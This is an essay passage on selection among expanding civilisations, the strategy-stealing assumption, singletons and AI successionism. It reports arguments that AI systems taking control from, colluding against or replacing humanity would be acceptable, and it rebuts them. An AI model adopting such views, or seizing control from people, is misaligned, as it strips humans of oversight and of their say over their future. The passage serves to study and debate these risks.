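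The model also applies only if there are enough generations for selection to work. Crossing a billion light-years in hops of ten light-years would take 100 million generations. *Space races* notes that settlement over long distances would involve few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have argued that one solar system contains enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. In that case there would be one generation between galaxies, and the senders' choices would matter much more than selection along the way.

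### What the slower side keeps

Suppose two civilisations start expanding at the same time from points d light-years apart, and the slower one travels at 1 − ε times the speed of the faster. In unlimited space, the faster one eventually surrounds the slower one. But the slower one arrives first everywhere inside a sphere about d/ε light-years across:

| Speed disadvantage (ε) | Width if they start 10 light-years apart | Width if they start 100 million light-years apart |
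|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 light-years | 10 billion light-years |
| One part in a million | 10 million light-years | 100 trillion light-years |
| One part in a billion | 10 billion light-years | 100,000 trillion light-years |

Because the universe is expanding, even light that leaves today will never reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light-years away. If the sphere is much wider than that, the faster side runs out of reachable space long before it can surround the slower one, and the two divide the reachable universe almost equally. The claim that any difference, however small, decides the outcome is therefore false in a universe like ours.

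The formula is less comforting for humans and AI systems that share the solar system, because d is then close to zero. They would compete for the same stars from the start, so the slower side would have to keep its disadvantage extremely small.

### Older civilisations and the silent sky

If machines reliably replace their makers, this may already have happened elsewhere. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) argued in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence is artificial. He estimated that the first intelligent beings could have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our galaxy four to five billion years ago.

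Dick bases his argument on what he calls the Intelligence Principle, the idea that cultures change mainly because they try to preserve and increase their knowledge and intelligence, and that they will raise their intelligence whenever they can. He expected a civilisation that lasted more than 1,000 years after entering the computer age to have become artificial. If civilisations last a billion years and are biological for only the first thousand, about one in a million of those existing at any time is biological.

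That conclusion doesn't require most civilisations to survive. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 collapse after a thousand years, while still biological, and one becomes artificial at that age and lasts a billion years. The biological phases then add up to a million years and the artificial phase to nearly a billion, so about 99.9% of the civilisations existing at a typical moment are artificial.

The principle itself is harder to defend. Dick acknowledges that no theory can predict how cultures evolve, and he relies on extending present trends and on forecasts by Moravec and Kurzweil. He also writes that a society fails to raise its intelligence at its peril. This is true if the society has rivals, but without them it could decide to stop raising its intelligence.

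No one has yet found any sign of these civilisations. This is surprising if spacefaring species are common, because one could cross the galaxy in a few million years. The puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox. Dick suggests that machines might prefer listening to biological species over contacting them. Under Hanson's model, a wave of colonists could have passed long ago and taken only the resources that supported rapid growth. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter blocked less than 1% of each star's light. His model can account for this if collecting starlight takes too long to be worthwhile. It also predicts debris, a shortage of the most useful resources, and a distant wall of colonisation. Astronomers had not looked carefully for any of these when he wrote.

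The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that selection would favour peaceful civilisations that barely expand, because aggressive ones would destroy themselves with their own weapons. But self-destruction would have to stop practically every aggressive civilisation, because one that escaped could take most of the galaxy.

The silence is evidence against the claim that civilisations are common and often turn into expanders we could see. If 1,000 older civilisations had arisen within view and each had a 1% chance of becoming such an expander, the chance that none did would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. We can't tell from the silence which part of the claim is wrong. We also can't tell whether machines usually replace their makers, since machines that did so and stayed at home would be just as hard to see.

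### Copying the winning strategy

Those who spend resources on anything besides growth seem bound to lose to those who spend only on growth. *The Great Filter* describes how colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered by the rest. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom described two scenarios that such competition might lead to. In one, people who live as software hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until no conscious mind remains. In the other, play and other enjoyable activities disappear because they no longer give a competitive advantage. Intelligence and complexity keep increasing in both scenarios.

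A patient coloniser can avoid the disadvantage by expanding as fast as its rivals and turning to what it values only when there is nothing left to claim. The instructions for this later phase would add very little to a ship that already has to carry engines, fuel and shielding. If they slowed it by one part in a billion, it would be one light-year behind after a billion light-years. That is less than the usual distance between stars near the Sun, so who reached a star first would often depend on luck. As long as patient colonisers behave exactly like the others, the covariance in the Price equation is zero and selection cannot favour either kind.

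Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied a similar idea to AI. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) uses to influence the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources can use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in some games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless extra move and then use that strategy.

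In Christiano's opening example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he imagines the humans dividing into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99% of the total.

Humans lose this share if they keep spending while the AI saves. If they spend an extra 0.1% of their wealth every year, the AI's wealth equals theirs after about 4,600 years, and they hold less than 0.5% of the total after 10,000 years. Spending a large amount once matters much less. If humans spent nine-tenths of their wealth at once and then invested as well as the AI, they would still hold about 91% of the total. The strategy therefore lets people spend much of their wealth now, but they can't keep spending a larger fraction of it each year than their most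 frugal rival does.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people might not understand an AI's subtler strategies well enough to copy them. He added that an AI that deferred to its owner's mistakes would do worse than one with no owner to obey. Christiano answered that an owner could ask an AI to make money and keep it under his control, without choosing the methods himself. Christiano was more worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

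### Competitors that enjoy the race

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks that human workers will not be able to compete with advanced AI at almost any job, but that human values might still compete if AI systems worked to promote them, as a security guard protects children whose parents hire him.

Carlsmith's hardest case is what he calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning most of a galaxy's resources let a coloniser reach the next galaxy 1% faster, someone who wants to fill galaxies with happy people would have a reason not to do it, because it would destroy the resources they came for. An AI that wants to fill galaxies with paperclips would have the same reason. Locusts would not, so the others could match their speed only by giving up most of what they hoped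 to gain.

Other differences could make strategies hard to copy. Some agents refuse to lie or steal, and some have fragile humans to protect. An agent that doesn't care what its successors value saves the effort of keeping their values stable, and one that launches its ships without reflecting gets a head start on one that reflects first.

How much locusts could take depends partly on how easily a star can be defended in war. If defence is easy, slower colonisers can keep the stars they reach first. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easy at about 80%. Carlsmith is wary of being so confident about a kind of war that nobody has fought.

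Carlsmith admits that he chose locusts because they have the advantage. Nobody has shown that competition would produce them. But he thinks competition pushes in that direction, because agents that start to value power for its own sake may compete slightly better than agents that want it for something else.

### Goals that do not mutate

Selection needs variation, and computers can prevent most of the accidental kind. Suppose an AI system's goals take up a billion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would collect about 1,000 errors in the first year. Now suppose the system keeps nine copies in different places, compares them once a year and restores each bit to the majority value. An error survives only if at least five copies of the same bit flip in the same year, which has a probability of about

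126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸.

If the copies fail independently, the chance of even one lasting error in the whole file over ten billion years is about one in a billion. By contrast, every human child is born with dozens of new mutations. If mutation were the only source of variation, digital goals could remain fixed for longer than the Earth has existed. This would allow lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time.

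Perfectly preserving a file that states a system's goals doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay constant. Current AI models don't store their goals in a separate file, because their goals and knowledge depend on the same weights. A system that keeps learning may change its goals, or come to understand the words that state them differently. It could keep an early version of itself to judge later ones, but the early version might not understand their plans.

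Error correction also doesn't remove variety that already exists or prevent anyone from deliberately creating more. If a billion systems have perfectly stable goals and one of them aims to grow as fast as possible, there is enough variation for selection to act on. Stable goals let a patient coloniser keep its promise to spend later, but they also keep a system that aims for the fastest growth from changing its aim.

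### Coordination and the singleton

In many races, all the competitors would prefer that everyone slow down. Two countries that build large arsenals out of fear of each other would both be better off with small ones, and colonisers who burn galaxies only to keep up with each other would be better off if they all stopped. Agreements can help here, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make them easier to enforce. But they don't help against locusts, who would rather burn galaxies than stop.

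Hendrycks proposed institutions in which AI systems jointly restrain any member that exploits the others, as a state restrains criminals. Such an institution can work even if some members are selfish, because a selfish system may still benefit from protection against its rivals. But the members must be able to detect violations, and their combined strength must exceed that of the violators. They could also collude against humans.

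In 2004, Bostrom proposed global coordination to control evolution by changing which traits succeed. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), he described a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent threats to its own rule. It could be anything from a world democracy to a single dominant AI. Bostrom argued that a singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might not be able to.

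A singleton could keep a faster-growing group from taking over without banning competition. If one group's wealth grows 0.1% a year faster than the rest, an annual tax of about 0.1% on that wealth cancels the advantage. Without the tax, the group would need about 10,000 years to become 22,000 times richer relative to the others. If the tax lapsed for one year in every hundred, it would need about a million years.

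An authority that could collect the tax everywhere would be difficult to establish and maintain. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Nobody can catch ships that have left at close to the speed of light, so any rules would have to take effect before departure. A singleton would also have to prevent selection among its own departments and officials, which could favour those best at gaining power inside it.

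### The cost of fixing the wrong values

A singleton that can stop every rival can also stop anyone who might correct its mistakes. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. An AI singleton that ignores human wishes ends selection by taking control from people, and in that sense it displaces humanity.

Whether a singleton is worth the risk depends on how bad the alternatives are. Suppose the best future is worth 100, an empty one is worth 0, and the one that open competition would lead to is worth 10. If a failed singleton leaves an empty future, building one is worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds 10%. If failure instead means a lasting tyranny worth −100, the chance must exceed 55%.

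Carlsmith considers measures that might be needed, such as bans on creating certain minds and limits on reproduction, technology and settlement in space. He compares them to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He worries about stagnation and totalitarian rule, and doubts that anyone would have enough foresight to control selection at every level. He still concluded in 2025 that the best futures would probably require considerable constraints on competition, at least against locusts.

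A questioner at the talk pointed out that a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness might lose to aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose to fully grown power-seekers, or get caught in an arms race with them. But he suspects no aliens are close enough to meet, because life is very rare and the universe is very large.

Small advantages are not a reason to lock in values early. If a group has a growth advantage of 0.1% a year, waiting a century to act against it means facing a group about 10% larger than it would have been without the advantage. There is much less time to act once the first fast, self-replicating ships launch, because a delay of even a few years could put them beyond anyone's reach.

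## Whether displacement would be progress

Restraining the fastest-growing machines is worth the danger only if humanity's displacement would be bad. Some people who expect displacement think it would be good, and journalists now call them AI successionists. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls the view highly influential and describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Attendees did not necessarily share the view, though. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo writes that she thinks successionism is uncommon, although she has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better took our place.

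### Why some people welcome it

Moravec called intelligent machines the children of our minds. In *Mind Children*, he described a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he did not mean this as a warning. He compared the machines of 1988 to newborns that would grow up within a century and eventually surpass everything we know. He expected them to leave to seek their fortunes, as other children do, while humanity, their aged parent, faded away. He thought very little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

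Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

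Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable, and he encourages people to be proud of it. He would count understanding the human mind as a triumph for science and the humanities, because people have been trying to do it for thousands of years. He also sees the universe changing from one in which living things copy themselves without understanding how they work to one in which AI systems are designed and may go on to design others. He ranks this change with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. In a 2023 talk on succession, he said that people should prepare for it instead of resisting it, and asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

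The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in *Life 3.0* (2017) hearing Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argue with Elon Musk at a party. By Tegmark's account, Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of "speciesism" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. Musk gave a harsher version when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk's account is not neutral, because he was suing a company that he says he helped found in response to Page's remark.

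Musk's position is no longer clear. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as approval of replacing humanity.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor". He told his audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries. He thinks we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and have forms of bliss that humans cannot imagine. His standard is more demanding than Sutton's fourth step, because a machine could gain all the power in the world without meeting it.

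*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the appeal of such views psychologically. People who help build AI while fearing that it will end humanity can relieve the tension by deciding that this outcome would be good. This may be true of some successionists, but a comforting belief can still be correct, so critics still have to answer their arguments.

### Inevitable, good, or wrong to resist

Successionists claim that succession is inevitable, that it is good, and that resisting it is wrong. None of these claims implies another, though they are easy to confuse. Death is inevitable, but that doesn't make it good or make medicine wrong. A new railway may be good for a country, but a family whose house is in the way does nothing wrong by going to court to keep it.

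If succession is inevitable, nobody has a duty to prevent it, but people may still be able to affect when it happens and what the successors are like. Sutton agrees that some forms of succession would be better than others. Patel pointed out that people would hesitate to hand power even to future humans if those humans were going to be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who holds power now, and that he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad. A bad state of the world is a reason to be open to change, but Patel's point was that the kind of change matters.

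Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with succession being inevitable, because a change that will happen whatever people want is not voluntary for those who refuse it. The first step of his argument describes present politics, which could change. If it did, succession might be avoidable, and people would have to decide whether they wanted it.

### From "will persist" to "ought to persist"

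In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then suddenly begin to say how they ought to be, without explaining how the second follows from the first. The evolutionary case for welcoming succession has this gap. To close it, a successionist needs an extra premise:

1. Machines will outlast humans.
2. Whatever outlasts its rivals ought to replace them.
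3. Therefore machines ought to replace humans.

The argument is now valid, but the second premise is hard to believe. It implies that a tyranny that crushed every democracy ought to have won, and so should a fungus that wiped out the world's frogs. It also gives successionists no reason to object to resistance. If people permanently banned advanced AI, humans would have outlasted their rivals, and by this premise they ought to have won.

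The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected this kind of reasoning in his lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893). He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Huxley thought society progresses morally by combating natural selection, which he called the cosmic process. People do this when they care for the sick or restrain the strong, with the aim of making as many people as possible fit to survive.

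Huxley's lecture shows that people who know what selection favours must still decide what is right. It does not prove that they should resist every product of evolution, since parental love is one.

Ten years later, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore criticised evolutionary ethics, including Herbert Spencer's treatment of "more evolved" conduct as better conduct. Moore argued that "good" does not simply mean "more evolved", because people can sensibly ask whether something more evolved is good, and disagree about the answer. If the two expressions meant the same thing, the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

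Philosophers have since found a limit to Moore's argument. Water is H₂O, but people could sensibly ask whether it was, because they could learn this only by studying water. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some unidentified natural property. But someone who thinks it is the ability to persist needs evidence for that, as chemists did for water, and the examples of the tyranny and the fungus are evidence against it.

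### What "superior" can mean

The belief that successors would be better often rests on the word "fittest", which sounds like praise. Andy Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, describes natural selection as the "almost tautological observation" that better replicators become more common. "Better" here means only better at replicating, and which organisms replicate best depends on their surroundings. Huxley said in his lecture that if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest organisms might be lichens, diatoms and the microbes that turn snow red. Nobody would call these an improvement on the plants and animals they had replaced.

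Likewise, in the market experiment with AI agents, the agents that did best when every word cost money would have gone bankrupt when errors cost money. Anyone who calls one kind of agent superior has to say for what purpose, and after that, the agent's fitness doesn't strengthen the claim.

Greater intelligence is a more attractive standard of progress, but it has a similar problem. A system with cruel goals would be worse if it were more intelligent, because it would be more likely to achieve them. People also don't think that being cleverer entitles someone to take another person's home or life. Sutton therefore needs to explain what makes his "greater beings" greater, apart from their abilities.

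In Pharyngula's *Biology don't care* (September 2026), the biologist PZ Myers objected to what he considered a "crude, mangled, ignorant" use of evolutionary concepts by AI advocates in an online conversation. He was not criticizing biologists such as Müller and Szathmáry, who warn of evolvable AI without recommending it. Phrases such as "the next step in cosmic evolution" deserve his criticism because Darwin's theory has no planned sequence of steps, but arguments based on measuring how AI variants differ, inherit traits and spread do not.

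In *Darwin in the machine*, Selin Nugen (2025) makes the related criticism that biological language encourages people to imagine AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals. Calling AI a species, for example, can distract attention from the companies that build it and decide where to use it. Moravec was more careful about this than some of his successors. In 1991 he called the resemblance between robots and evolving animals only a "loose parallel".

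### Successors with lives of their own

A better case for succession is based on the welfare of machines rather than on evolution. If AI systems had experiences, and their lives went well or badly for them, those lives would matter morally, just as human and animal lives do. A future with enormous numbers of flourishing machines might then contain far more of value than a human future could. Faggella's image of the flame belongs to this kind of argument, as does the title of his interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

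In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society far richer and more technologically advanced than ours, but in which no one is conscious or has welfare that matters morally. He called it "a Disneyland without children". It might have factories, research and trade on a vast scale, but no one would enjoy any of it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* describes an even emptier future, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The AI isn't conscious, makes no art, and does science only to improve its paperclip machinery. It would have won the evolutionary contest completely, but what Faggella calls the flame would not have survived.

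Over drinks after the symposium, Vox's reporter heard a researcher from a large AI company say he was content for humans not to survive, because the human spirit would live on in AI systems, which have learned from human writing. But libraries also preserve human writing, and few people would think humanity had survived if only its libraries were left.

Vox argues against successionism by saying that value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that the universe itself would benefit from more intelligence. But if AI systems are conscious, their lives would be valuable to them, so the argument would not refute Faggella.

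### Whether humans would have to make way

Even if AI systems had valuable lives, it would not follow that they should replace us, and objecting to speciesism does not imply it either. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that equal interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species. By that principle, a conscious AI would have a claim to consideration, and so would eight billion humans, who have a strong interest in staying alive. If Page did say that human extinction would be fine, he was dismissing the interests of one group entirely, which is what people use the word to condemn.

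The disagreement partly depends on how to compare populations. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing overall, so a trillion happy machines could outweigh the loss of humanity. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Killing people meets that condition, but failing to build a machine does not, since the machine never exists. Philosophers have strong objections to both views, and any case for replacement that needs the total view faces the objections to it. Even someone who holds the total view has no reason to prefer replacement if humans and machines can share the available space.

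In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile Torres (2026) calls such sharing totally implausible, because humans would be useless to more capable beings and would use up resources those beings wanted. Torres also says that many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI successionism still want transformed, digital versions of themselves to replace humanity, and expects ordinary humans to die out in that case too. This prediction could be wrong, since people protect mountain gorillas, which are of little practical use to them. Whether successors would protect humans depends on what they value, and it is doubtful that a successor that did not would be "worthy".

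Displacement could also leave everyone alive but without control. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Connor Williams defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this, and says it is extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea in late 2026, though Williams doubts he meant it.

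Supporters of a handover usually want the AI to be benevolent, so they do not need to believe that whatever wins is good. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent enough, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most people would have agreed to the handover. The objection about consent would hold even if the AI ruled well, just as a kind guardian wrongs a competent adult by taking over his affairs without permission.

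### What we would need to know about AI minds

People would need to know whether AI systems have experiences before they could judge the moral case for successors, and conversation is weak evidence either way. In spring 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins gave Claude the text of a novel he was writing. Claude's understanding of it moved him so much that he published an essay with the subtitle "Claude appears to be conscious". The Conspicuous Cognition Podcast later discussed the essay, and Myers ridiculed Dawkins in Pharyngula's *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?* (2026). A serious problem with Dawkins's evidence is that Claude learned from a vast amount of writing by conscious people, so it could produce sensitive remarks about a novel whether or not it felt anything.

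The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test in 2017 to get around this problem. Researchers would keep an AI from learning anything about consciousness, then see whether it came up with ideas such as a mind leaving its body. Current language models have already been trained on text about such ideas, so it cannot be a fair test for them. Failing the test would also be little evidence that an AI lacks consciousness, since a baby would fail too.

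Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a digital computer could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information that it makes available to many of its specialised processes at once, and a computer program could do this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical arrangement of causes and effects in a system, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. If the second theory is right, successors running on today's kind of hardware would form the empty society Bostrom describes, however humanlike they seemed.

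People would also need to know whether the machines' experiences were good. A conscious system that suffered would make the future worse, especially if it were copied a billion times. People would need to know how to count minds, since one model can hold a million conversations at once, which might involve a million subjects, one, or none. The answers would also have to remain true of later generations of machines, because competition could remove consciousness if it used computing power without improving performance, as in one of Bostrom's long-run scenarios.

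Uncertainty about all this is sometimes offered as a reason to proceed anyway, because the possible gain is so large. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a future of flourishing machines is worth 100, an empty one is worth 0, and a future of suffering machines is worth −100. Suppose also that the chance of flourishing is 10%:

| | Replace humans now | Find out first, and replace them only if the machines would flourish |
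|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of an empty future | 10 | 10.9 |
| 80% chance of an empty future, 10% of suffering | 0 | 10.9 |

In the first row, replacing humans now seems to beat keeping them for ever by 10 to 1, but finding out first does better in both rows, because humans stay if the machines turn out to be empty or miserable. These figures count only total value and ignore any wrong done to the people replaced, so successionists could not reasonably ask for more favourable ones. They assume that someone can eventually find out and that waiting loses little value. If a delay lost 1% of the value of a flourishing future, the second column would fall from 10.9 to 10.8.
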